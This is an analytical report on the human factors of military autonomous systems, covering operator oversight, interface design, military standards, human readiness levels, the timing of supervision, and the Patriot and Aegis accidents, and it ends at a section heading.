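# Human factors for military autonomous systems: why oversight, teammate interfaces and documentation are immature

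## What is human-factors practice, and what does military autonomy ask of it?

Human factors, which British researchers called ergonomics, is the discipline that fits equipment, tasks, training and organisation to what people can and cannot do. Its specialists, mostly psychologists and engineers, work on cockpits, control rooms, hospital equipment and, in recent years, autonomous systems. These are machines that, once activated, carry out some functions without further human input. Armed forces use them to fly drones, steer vessels and guide weapons in the last seconds of flight. They also use decision-support systems, software that recommends or summarises while a person formally decides, to sort intelligence and propose targets. In all these uses a person remains answerable for the result, and human-factors specialists ask whether anyone could do the job the design leaves to that person.

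The discipline has military roots. In the Second World War, pilots of the B-17 bomber crashed while landing and taxiing because they confused the landing-gear lever with the flap lever. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that pilots of the C-47 transport, whose two levers sat apart and worked differently, did not make this mistake. As The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts, he fixed a small rubber-tired wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other, and the confusion almost disappeared. In May 1945 the US Army Air Forces ordered a permanent Psychology Branch at Wright Field in Ohio. *50 Years of Human Engineering* (Green, Self and Ellifritt, 1995) reprints the memoir of an early member, Walter Grether, who recalled that about 75% of major accidents were attributed to pilot error in accident statistics and suggested that designers' errors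 had led the pilots into many of them.

The branch's first chief, Paul Fitts, and his colleague R. E. Jones tested that suspicion by collecting 270 accounts of pilots misreading or misinterpreting their instruments. Their report, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), sorted the accounts into nine kinds of error. Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet made up 13% of the accounts. Pilots at every level of experience made such errors, and Fitts and Jones concluded that proper instrument design should remove most of them, though only after much more research. The accounts relied on pilots' memories of mistakes, so they show what kinds of error occurred but are weak evidence of how often each occurred in flight.

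### What the specialists do

Work on a system usually begins with task analysis. The specialist watches and interviews people who do the job, then writes down each step, the information it requires, the time available and the ways it can go wrong. One of Grether's colleagues, Julien Christensen, flew with B-29 navigators on very long missions, mostly over the Arctic, to record how they divided their time and where they had trouble.

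The next step is allocation of function, the division of work between person and machine. Fitts published the best-known guide to it in 1951. On his list, people are better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines are better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work and doing many things at once. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a paper on future warships, Frizell and Weir (2024) find the list still remarkably relevant, but they also illustrate a weakness in it. In their example, a team leader has several operators, each controlling one subtask. The navy automates two of the posts and gives one remaining operator the job of monitoring both. The machine has taken over two tasks, but the change has created a third, prolonged watching, which people do badly and which nobody planned.

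Interface design determines what the person sees, hears and can operate. Training design determines what people must practise, how often, and on what equipment. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Finally, specialists have representative users perform representative tasks and measure errors, speed and strain. Christensen compared several designs of the navigators' course-drawing plotter in this way, then designed an improved version that became the Air Force standard.

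All of this is harder with a machine that changes its own course of action than with a plotter, and the field has developed terms for what people need when they work with such machines. The definition of situation awareness below follows the three levels that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995.

| Term | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next | A watch officer sees a radar contact, recognises an attack run, and expects the aircraft in range within two minutes |
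| Workload | The demand a task makes on a person's attention and capacity | One soldier flies a drone, answers the radio and listens for enemy drones overhead |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what it fails to flag | An analyst approves a building because the software ranked it first, and overlooks the unmarked clinic next door |
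| Calibrated trust | Trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand | A crew relies on an image classifier in clear daylight and checks every label in fog |
| Human in the loop | The system acts only after a person approves | A missile battery fires only when its operator approves that target |
| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person intervenes | A ship's gun engages incoming missiles unless its operator stops it |
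| Operating envelope (engineers say "operational design domain") | The conditions for which a system was designed and tested | A supply vehicle proven on dry roads drives into mud and smoke |

People who use the term "meaningful human control" agree that humans should have real control over a system's decisions, not just nominal approval, but they disagree about what that requires. A NATO working group, whose definition appears in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, set five conditions. The person must have freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and alter its behaviour, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict both the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment. Under these conditions, an officer who has five seconds to approve a target on a screen does not have meaningful control.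 The US Department of Defense's 2012 rule is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a later congressional analysis read as broad human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, but not real-time control. An engagement could therefore satisfy the US rule without meeting the NATO group's conditions.

### The job that automation leaves behind

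Some of the difficulty predates computers that recognise targets. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can increase the problems of its human operator. She wrote that designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets an arbitrary collection of hard cases, often with little support for handling them.

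Two duties usually survive: taking over when something goes wrong, and watching for the moment when it does.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas novices repeatedly overshoot and correct. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall, since people easily retrieve only what they use often. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but a sudden takeover doesn't allow that time. Since a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, the operator at that moment needs more skill than average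 and a lighter load. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never have a chance to acquire.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 which found that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Her deepest objection is that people are given "an impossible task" when they have to supervise a machine that replaced them because it decides better or faster. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, at a speed no person can follow, its supervisor cannot check that it is applying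 its rules correctly and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The most reliable systems, which need help least often, may therefore need the most spending on operator training.

Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies. The half-hour limit fits a sentry at an air-defence screen far better than a pilot steering a drone by hand. She also did not claim that automation always makes things worse. One study she reviewed found that people controlling a single simple process did better by hand, while people in a busy cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot. Automation seems to help most when the person is already overloaded, as people are in much of combat.

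In a 1997 paper, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley defined two ways this partnership fails, using terms that researchers still use. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring or decide badly, and "disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, took up both ideas.

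False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare the event is. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor detects 99% of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects, and that one object in a thousand is hostile. Among a thousand objects, it will flag the one hostile drone and about ten harmless ones, so about ten in eleven alarms are false. A crew that learns to ignore this sensor is responding sensibly, even though the sensor's specifications look excellent.

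They used another term, "abuse", for cases where designers and managers automate functions without regard to human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. The single monitor in Frizell and Weir's warship team has a job of this kind. Frizell and Weir also describe how such a job could go wrong on a highly automated warship. The ship suffers battle damage, a system that normally runs itself reaches its limits, and the crew must take over at short notice. The operator has not followed the preceding events and is out of practice, and the task may well be a secondary duty. Enemy action gives no warning, whereas a driver can expect some before an automated car leaves the type of road its maker certified it for.

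*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the discipline's usual remedies, including procedures and training, treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though hardly any of them would function unless people adapted them to circumstances. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from European industry, universities and defence ministries, says designers should not rely solely on people as the ultimate failsafe when technology fails. This advice is consistent both with that argument and with the view that people are the weak part of the system.

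### A drone operator's third flight

The human-factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) follows one drone operator through a fictional attack. The agency's working group wrote the scenario partly for readers who know little about military operations.

Her battalion is defending a position against a larger force, and she has to immobilise enemy armoured personnel carriers. She is experienced with first-person-view drones, which operators fly through a live video feed. This model carries a shaped charge and can also track a target and steer itself into it. She trained on that function recently and is using it in the field for the third time. A teammate beside her shares her video feed and watches the sky, because enemy drones target drone operators.

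She launches several kilometres behind the front, so the drone must first fly over her own side's troops. While it does, she wants to be certain the autonomous mode is off. The software cannot tell friend from foe, because both armies use similar vehicles and the drone has limited processing power. Jamming also often cuts the link in this area. The interface requires her to confirm the mode and then, separately, the target, but she still worries about a slip.

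The carriers come into view, and the interface begins to track them automatically while the picture quality rises and falls. She can fly the attack by hand, but her skill won't help if the signal drops. She can wait for a better signal, but she would then be fighting closer to her own troops. Or she can let software fly the final approach, though it may struggle with fast vehicles in dust. Her teammate reports that another operator has just tried it by hand and lost the connection on the final approach. She switches to autonomous mode. Her teammate confirms that the carriers are still some distance from friendly forces, she confirms the target, and she flies towards it.

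The video cuts out several hundred metres short of the carrier. She has never lost the signal so far from a target. She does not know whether the drone is still on course, and she cannot call off the attack. Her teammate, who has a feed from a second aircraft high above, tells her that the carrier has been hit and immobilised. She has little time to think about it because her next drone is ready to fly.

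The other operator's lost drone is the best argument for the autonomous function. The working group's long list of benefits includes better situation awareness and lower workload, but it also lists worse situation awareness and higher workload among the harms. These may both be right at different moments, because extra video and position data help her until the link fails, and afterwards she has only her teammate's voice. The scenario includes no measurements, so it can't be used to determine which effect is larger. It does show that she depends on three safeguards, and armed forces that field such weapons depend on the same ones.

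One is oversight, a person's ability to monitor a system, understand what it is doing, and correct or stop it in time. When she confirms the target she is in the loop. Once the link has gone she is neither in it nor on it, and the working group states plainly that aborting the final engagement is then impossible. It proposes a "human-before-the-loop" approach instead, in which commanders settle the rules of engagement and the drone's recovery actions beforehand. Human control then consists of limits set in advance: permitted areas, times, targets and rules. Whether that is enough depends on the definition. The American rule of 2012 leaves room for it, whereas the NATO group's conditions of time and influence lapse with the video feed. Bainbridge had a stricter answer for failures too fast for human reaction. They need a reliable automatic response, and where none is possible and the cost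 of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process at all. She had nuclear reactors in mind, but a weapon that cannot recognise its own side comes close to her description. (How well supervisors catch errors while they still have a working link is a separate matter, with experiments of its own.)

She also depends on the interface. It shows her which mode the drone is in, and the double confirmation guards against an accidental switch. It does not show the drone's chance of success against a fast vehicle in dust, and the working group recommends giving operators such an estimate in a form that does not overload them. Without one, she has little to base her trust on except a colleague's failure and her own impression of the dust. After three flights, she can learn almost nothing from one more hit about how the tracker will perform in rain or at dusk, although it may well make her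 more willing to use it.

Documentation, the last of the three, mattered before she took off, because somebody had to tell her what the drone does when it loses its target. The working group poses this as a question for training, asking whether the drone tries to find the same vehicle again or looks for another. If the software cannot distinguish one army's vehicles from the other's, looking for another would put her own side at risk, and she would need to know that the drone does this before choosing where to switch the mode on. Her instructors can pass on the answer only if the developer has established it, tested it and written it down. They would also have to check it again after each update, since the working group expects newer versions of the software to behave differently.

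## How mature is the practice, and by what measure?

In a mature practice, developers would routinely establish what a drone does after it loses its target. Five conditions cover most of what people mean by "mature": buyers and builders agree on what a system must do for its users; they can measure whether it does; someone has checked that the measurement methods predict how people perform in service; there are enough trained specialists to apply those methods; and records from use show that the systems work.

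Chapanis's cockpit levers come close to meeting all five. The requirement that a pilot be able to tell the levers apart by touch is easy to state, anyone can count how often pilots confuse them, and his remedy worked. An equivalent requirement is much harder to write for a drone that steers itself through the last few hundred metres. Requiring that its operator "understand" it does not specify what she has to know, how soon, or how often she may be wrong.

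### Crewed aircraft and ships

The practice as a whole is hard to call immature, given its record with crewed aircraft and ships. Revision H of the US military's design standard MIL-STD-1472, *Human Engineering* (2020), runs to 456 pages and gives general design criteria for military systems, equipment and facilities. A history of the British rules by INCOSE (2016), the systems engineers' professional body, starts with a joint working group of the defence ministry and industry in 1989 and lists more than a dozen standards, guides and handbooks between 1992 and 2015. Australia's military aviation safety regulator, DASA, requires aircraft designs to satisfy MIL-STD-1472, an older British standard or the civil rules for the aircraft type, and says that most commercial manufacturers still apply the American military standard. This wide adoption is good evidence that people agree on the requirements,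 but it doesn't show by itself that pilots make fewer errors in cockpits that comply.

Most of this knowledge applies unchanged to autonomous systems. An operator has to read labels in sunlight and work switches with gloves on whether or not the machine steers itself. A designer who had never worked on autonomy could have proposed the fictional drone's double confirmation.

Some of the knowledge specific to autonomy is old as well. Bainbridge described the supervisor's predicament in 1983. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and the Air Force Research Laboratory turned later research into a procedure for engineers in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018). An engineer interviews experienced operators about the autonomy they envisage, the automation they have now and the hard decisions they have faced, and derives requirements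 from the answers. If programmes neglect such guidance, the fault is theirs, and the discipline may be more mature than its critics think. But the interviews don't establish that the requirements are the right ones. Operators can describe in detail the hard decisions they make with existing equipment, but they can only guess which decisions a machine they have never used will leave to them.

### What the rules leave open

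*Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (MIL-STD-46855A, 2011), the Department of Defense's companion to the product standard MIL-STD-1472, covers the work of developing the product. The contractor lists everything the system must do and assigns each function to people, hardware or software, or to a combination of them. It then breaks every function that involves a person into tasks. For each task, it works out the performance required, how much depends on the task and the conditions under which people will carry it out, and compares those demands with what the intended users can do. Later it tests the design with representative users in real or realistically simulated surroundings. A qualified practitioner must run this programme as a member of the engineering team, so the contract requires trained staff wherever the standard applies.

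It applies only where a contract invokes it, and the buyer may choose to include only parts of it. Contractors must quantify task requirements only "where possible". The practitioner "should" have authority to sign off the relevant parts of the design, but this is a recommendation, not a requirement. These loopholes apply to crewed helicopters as much as to drones.

*MIL-STD-46855A* calls for designers to settle who or what performs each function, which is harder for autonomous systems. Designers can do this for a conventional autopilot, but on the fictional drone either the operator or the tracker can fly the final approach, and jamming may determine which one does in mid-flight. Systems that developers retrain after delivery create another problem. The standard obliges contractors to keep their analyses current with the design effort, most of which ends before the system enters service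 in an ordinary purchase. A buyer who wants the analysis redone after each update would have to pay for it in the contract.

The design standard has a similar gap. A feedback clause in an edition of MIL-STD-1472, the *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering*, requires that users be able to learn the system's operating mode and availability "at all times". The drone's interface can meet that clause until the video cuts out. Even before then, the operator can't tell from a correct display of "autonomous" whether the tracker is following the right vehicle.

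British rules reach further in one respect, because Defence Standard 00-251, *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 0* (2016), applies to every UK defence purchase with a human element, whatever its size or duration. The buyer and supplier may agree to adapt how, and how far, the supplier demonstrates compliance. The later edition, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), likewise frames its requirements as a contract between one acquirer and one supplier. This flexibility is sensible for a standard that covers both radios and submarines, but for a learning system it leaves the hardest question, what would count as sufficient evidence, to two parties who may have no precedent. A separate British policy, JSP 936, covers AI specifically.

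The United States has a more specific rule for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, whose 2012 text contains the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, also covers the interface. The January 2023 version requires the interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements include no pass mark, so each programme has to decide what trained operators must understand, how many of them must understand it, and under how much stress.

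General standards can hardly set numeric thresholds, since no single number of seconds suits both a torpedo and a supply truck. Each programme therefore derives its own. Designers of a new fighter can start from the previous one and decades of records from its pilots, but designers of a weapon that chooses its own final path have few earlier systems to compare it with. They have agreed general requirements, but most of the measurable criteria have yet to be written.

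### Human readiness levels

A single system can also be scored for maturity. Defence programmes have long rated technology on NASA's nine technology readiness levels, which run from basic principles to operational use. In 2010 Hector Acosta proposed a parallel scale for the human side of a system at a meeting of the Aerospace Medical Association. Two working groups developed it, and it became an American national standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021, in September 2021. "Readiness" here describes the equipment, not whether a particular soldier is fit for duty that day.

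The table shows, side by side, condensed versions of the technology levels in *Maturation of the Human Readiness Level Scale* (See, 2020) and the human levels in *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025).

| Level | Technology readiness | Human readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers report basic principles | Researchers report basic principles of human performance and behaviour |
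| 2 | Developers formulate a concept and a use for it | Specialists define human-centred concepts, uses and guidelines |
| 3 | Analysis or experiment supports the concept | The team sets requirements for human performance and for people's interaction with the technology |
| 4 | Key elements work in a laboratory | The team completes modelling, tests of parts of the task, and comparisons of design options |
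| 5 | Key elements work in a relevant environment | Evaluators study prototypes in simulations of parts of the mission |
| 6 | A representative version works in a relevant environment | The team demonstrates the mature design in a high-fidelity simulation or a real environment |
| 7 | The final development version works in an operational environment | Representative users test the design in an operational environment, with the system's hardware and software |
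| 8 | The actual product passes its tests | Representative users test the completed system in mission operations, and the design gains approval |
| 9 | Forces use the product in operations | Forces use the system successfully across its operating envelope and systematically monitor how people perform with it |

An assessor works up through the levels by answering yes/no questions. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, describes a draft with 74 questions. One question at the first level was whether the team had identified the potential key characteristics of its users. Each level also had exit criteria and a list of the evidence an assessor should see before moving on.

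Suppose the makers of the fictional drone had used the scale. At level 3 they might have required that an operator can name the current mode within two seconds while listening to a teammate. At level 5 they would cut the video link in a simulator and record what operators believed the drone was doing. At level 7 ordinary soldiers would fly the real drone through dust and jamming on a training area. At level 9 the army would keep records of operators' errors in dust, rain and dusk. If the makers stopped after the early laboratory studies, the drone's human readiness would be 4. Its technology readiness could still be 9 because forces use it in combat, and the wording of the technology scale doesn't require tests with ordinary soldiers at the controls.

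The usual historical example of such a gap is the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *The Human Touch* (2022), the US Army designed it to hit 60% of the time, but in soldiers' hands the original design would have hit only 30% of the time. Firing it took 18 steps. The Army also found incomplete task analyses and no requirement that a person be able to carry the weapon. *The Human Touch* implies that the Army found these problems before it fielded that design, whereas See presents the missile as already fielded, at technology level 9, and relies on a 1986 newspaper story. The example illustrates the idea well, but neither version is an adequate measure of the harm from neglecting human factors.

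Evidence that the scale works is weaker than its official standing suggests. Members of the working group tested it by choosing past projects whose human-factors failures they knew at first hand, then looking for the first question that would have exposed each failure. This shows that the questions cover known kinds of problems, but it cannot show that an assessor who did not know the outcome would have answered "no" at the right moment.

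The group also tested whether different people reach the same rating. Each member read a scenario alone and picked the first relevant question. The analysts then compared these picks with an expert's on an index from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Salazar and colleagues describe the test but don't give its result. Everyone who submitted ratings already knew the field, so a good result would have been weak evidence of how well a hurried programme office would do.

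The standard defines the levels but no process for generating the data that a rating needs, as Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*. The standard relies instead on whatever policies an organisation already has. Two programmes could therefore both claim level 6 based on very different trials.

Yalim and Handley add problems specific to AI. They applied the scale to software that ranks maintenance jobs, using separate technical and social checks at each level, a division that is not in the standard. Developers retrain such software, and its behaviour can change unnoticed between formal assessments, so that a rating of 8 describes only an earlier version. Yalim and Handley propose repeating the assessment after every "significant" update, but they admit that deciding which updates are significant is subjective.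 Many of the social checks, such as whether users' trust is well calibrated, have no standard objective measure. Yalim and Handley also report that support for the scale comes from case studies and theory, and that robust evidence that it reduces errors or costs is still needed.

The US military has still adopted the human readiness scale, as the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). In the announcement, Chris DeLuca, the official in charge, said that the department had until then been unable to quantify the maturity of human-systems integration, the process that brings human-factors work into the design and purchase of a system. He called this "a critical gap". His remark covers all the department's purchases, including crewed systems, so it weakens the claim that the traditional practice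 is mature in every respect. Cockpit designers had detailed criteria for displays and controls, but their managers had no common way to report whether the whole system was ready for its crew. The announcement advises programmes to advance on both scales together, but it sets no minimum human level that a system must reach before soldiers receive it.

### What expert groups have asked for

The fullest outside assessment is the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force. Its committee considered AI in command and control, where people would have to direct and oversee the machines. Like Bainbridge, the committee concluded that people often struggle in that role, and it partly blamed designs that give them too little information or too little to do. It called for better methods of setting requirements and of designing and evaluating human-AI teams, and for considerable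 research into how to train them. It also concluded that systems would need "new breakthroughs" in how they present information to keep people aware of a fast-moving situation while supervising on the loop.

The study set out 57 research objectives and sorted them into work for the next five years, for years six to ten and for years eleven to fifteen. The committee wrote that it could not fully rank them because all were important. It also described the whole set as a prerequisite for introducing AI safely into critical situations. On its timetable, the last of that work falls in the second half of the 2030s, but armed forces have not waited for it. The content of the list is better evidence of immaturity than its length, which is weak evidence because any committee that sets out to identify research needs will find some. The experts asked for better ways to write requirements and evaluate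 results, which a mature practice would already have.

The US Navy found 57 objectives too many to fund. It brought 23 specialists in human factors and computer science to the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, with three serving sailors to speak for the fleet, and they settled on five priorities:

- measures of how effective a human-AI team is (near term)
- testbeds, meaning shared experimental set-ups in which to study such teams (near term)
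- ways for people and AI to share tasks that go beyond a fixed division of labour (middle term)
- AI that keeps track of what its human teammates are doing (far term)
- development teams that combine the necessary disciplines (far term)

The participants put measurement first because much of the other research depends on it, and they recognised that somebody would have to define what to assess, and why, before building a testbed. The last priority, mixed teams for AI, is surprising because the participants treated it as a distant goal, partly for organisational reasons, although MIL-STD-46855A had required a qualified practitioner on the engineering team since 2011. The workshop was small and served one navy's planning, so its order of priorities may not suit an army or an air force. Still, these specialists chose measurement from the whole list, which supports the view that human-machine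 teams lack agreed measures.

The European Defence Agency working group behind the drone scenario drew up eighteen requirements, HF-01 to HF-18, through months of discussion among engineers, lawyers, ethicists, military staff and human-factors specialists. Under these requirements, interfaces should make it unambiguous who has control throughout a mission (HF-08). The group also recommends modelling the situations in which a person is the main backup, including boredom, fatigue and a broken communications link (HF-12). Operators should train often enough to stay competent (HF-13), and the team that designs and checks the system should include qualified human-factors professionals (HF-17). People should be able to observe, predict, understand and direct the AI's behaviour (HF-18).

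These cover much of what the drone operator needed, but they share the weakness of Directive 3000.09: none of the eighteen contains a figure that a tester could use. HF-13, for instance, requires "sufficient frequency", but because skills fade, as Bainbridge pointed out, an instructor most needs to know how many weeks to leave between sessions. The working group called its work "not a formal requirements definition process", and the list is best read as an agenda for which the group expected others to supply the thresholds. The group firmly agreed that human-factors requirements are necessary at every stage from design to maintenance. It also wrote that people still do not fully understand how human and machine team members divide tasks, and it considered it particularly important to choose the right criteria for judging such teams and ways to measure them.

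There is less information about what armed forces do than advice about what they should do. One small piece of evidence comes from a session at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul, summarised in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024). More of the audience disagreed than agreed that "human performance is measured when using AI-enabled systems". If those who disagreed are right about military practice, that would be damning, because armed forces cannot improve or certify human performance that they do not measure.

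The poll is too weak to support that conclusion. Helmer and colleagues give no vote counts. Only 20% of the audience did test and evaluation as their core work. The others had backgrounds in fields such as diplomacy, law, human rights and defence policy, and few of them would have had first-hand knowledge of a trial. Over half of the same audience agreed, with little dissent, that forces test AI systems with human operators before use and evaluate how effective the systems are with those operators, which would be hard to do without measuring human performance. Respondents may have thought the disputed statement was about monitoring after a system enters service, which would correspond to human readiness level 9. The wording also leaves it unclear whether they were describing what forces do or what human-centred testing ought to include. Researchers would learn more by asking testers about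 each programme separately and requesting to see the data.

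## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's errors in time?

To stop a machine's mistake, a supervisor has to notice that something may be wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and operate the right control. Then the command has to reach the machine. Each step takes time, and together they must fit between the moment when the error first becomes visible and the moment when nobody can undo its effect:

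time to notice + understand + decide + act + transmit < time until the effect is irreversible

Suppose an air-defence crew has 30 seconds to stop an automatic launch against a doubtful radar track. They need 3 seconds to notice it, 20 to check with a neighbouring radar, 5 to decide and 2 to press the button, and the order takes 1 second to arrive. That adds up to 31 seconds, so they are too late. A faster button could bring the total under 30 seconds, but the crew would still be too late if the neighbouring radar took 40 seconds to answer. Designers therefore need to know how long people take in the slow cases, which an average doesn't show.

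The effect of a late decision depends on what the machine does by default. If the supervisor is on the loop, the machine acts unless she stops it, so its error goes ahead. A weapon with a supervisor in the loop does not fire until she approves, so a real incoming missile may land. Crews who must approve each shot are therefore also under time pressure, which gives them a reason to approve quickly and check less.

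| Step | Battery facing a fast missile | Drone whose link has failed | List of targets for a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alarm draws attention within seconds | The operator sees at once that the video has gone | A wrong entry may look exactly like a correct one |
| Understand | The crew has seconds to tell a real missile from a false track | She cannot see where the drone is heading | The reviewer needs evidence from outside the file |
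| Decide | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes or hours, if there are enough reviewers |
| Act | One control | One control | Remove the entry |
| Command arrives | Almost at once | Never | Easily, until the weapon is on its way |

The missile crew usually runs out of time at the second step, understanding. The fictional drone operator could complete every step that depends on her, but her command cannot reach the drone, so better training would not help. People reviewing a target list have by far the most time, but they may not notice the error at all. The time condition is therefore necessary for oversight but not sufficient.

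### A thousand targets in a day

Even when supervisors have a long time to catch errors, it runs out if they have many decisions to review. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and identifying targets, made the coordinated barrage possible.

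The average time available for each target is the number of reviewers at work, multiplied by the length of the period and divided by the number of targets. With 1,000 targets a day, one reviewer working round the clock would have 86 seconds per target, and ten would have 14.4 minutes. If a proper check took an hour, the force would need about 42 reviewers working at any moment, or 125 people in three eight-hour shifts.

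All these staffing figures are assumptions. Planners may have prepared many of the targets weeks or months earlier, with far more time for each, in which case the 86 seconds would apply only to a final look before the strike. But the older a target's file is, the more likely it is that something on the ground has changed.

Software of this kind also reduces the number of people who handle each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If twenty people spent an eight-hour shift only reviewing 1,000 targets, each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time. Some of the 2,000 presumably did work that had nothing to do with preventing mistakes, but others would have had a chance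 to spot one.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US military has supervised weapons that can fire by themselves since the 1980s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account of one of them, the Army's Patriot air-defence system, by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

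Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot covers lower, more cluttered airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Early studies Hawley worked on supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to handle each engagement step by step. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with the result that it came to rely on the mode. He warned against this in 1992 but, by his account, had no effect.

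In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. These were two of Patriot's eleven engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in that war. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Either he did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or he forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

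An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch, which would mean he failed despite having enough time. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. If he is right, the evidence existed, but nobody under those conditions could have made sense of it fast enough. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question combines Bainbridge's two problems, prolonged watching and sudden takeover.

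Hawley's account vindicates his own warning, so a second source is useful. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a 2005 Defense Science Board review that also faulted Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. CSET counts three incidents because it includes one in which somebody mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. The two aircraft losses killed three people. CSET also reports that the system was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and that an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's emphasis on automatic mode. If CSET is correct, at least one crew approved an attack that it should have refused.

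The Navy's Aegis has nearly the same modes as the Army's Patriot, but the Navy governs it very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics said Patriot training favoured rote drills over judgement. The Navy has several qualified sailors identify each radar track, even when Aegis could do so alone, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

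This did not prevent the worst accident involving either system. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Unlike the Patriot crews, who trusted the machine too much, the Vincennes crew disregarded correct information from it. The comparison shows that a service's rules and training can change how people supervise almost identical equipment. It can't show which service's approach is safer, because it covers a handful of accidents under different threats, and CSET has no error rates per engagement.

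Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes such accidents to how the military buys and develops software. In one Patriot failure, the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely because it had been running continuously for so long. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer that long without restarting it. Ding blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors. His explanation also suggests that supervisors can't be expected to catch every such fault, since they could hardly have seen on their screens that the computer's timing had drifted.

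### Experiments on wrong advice

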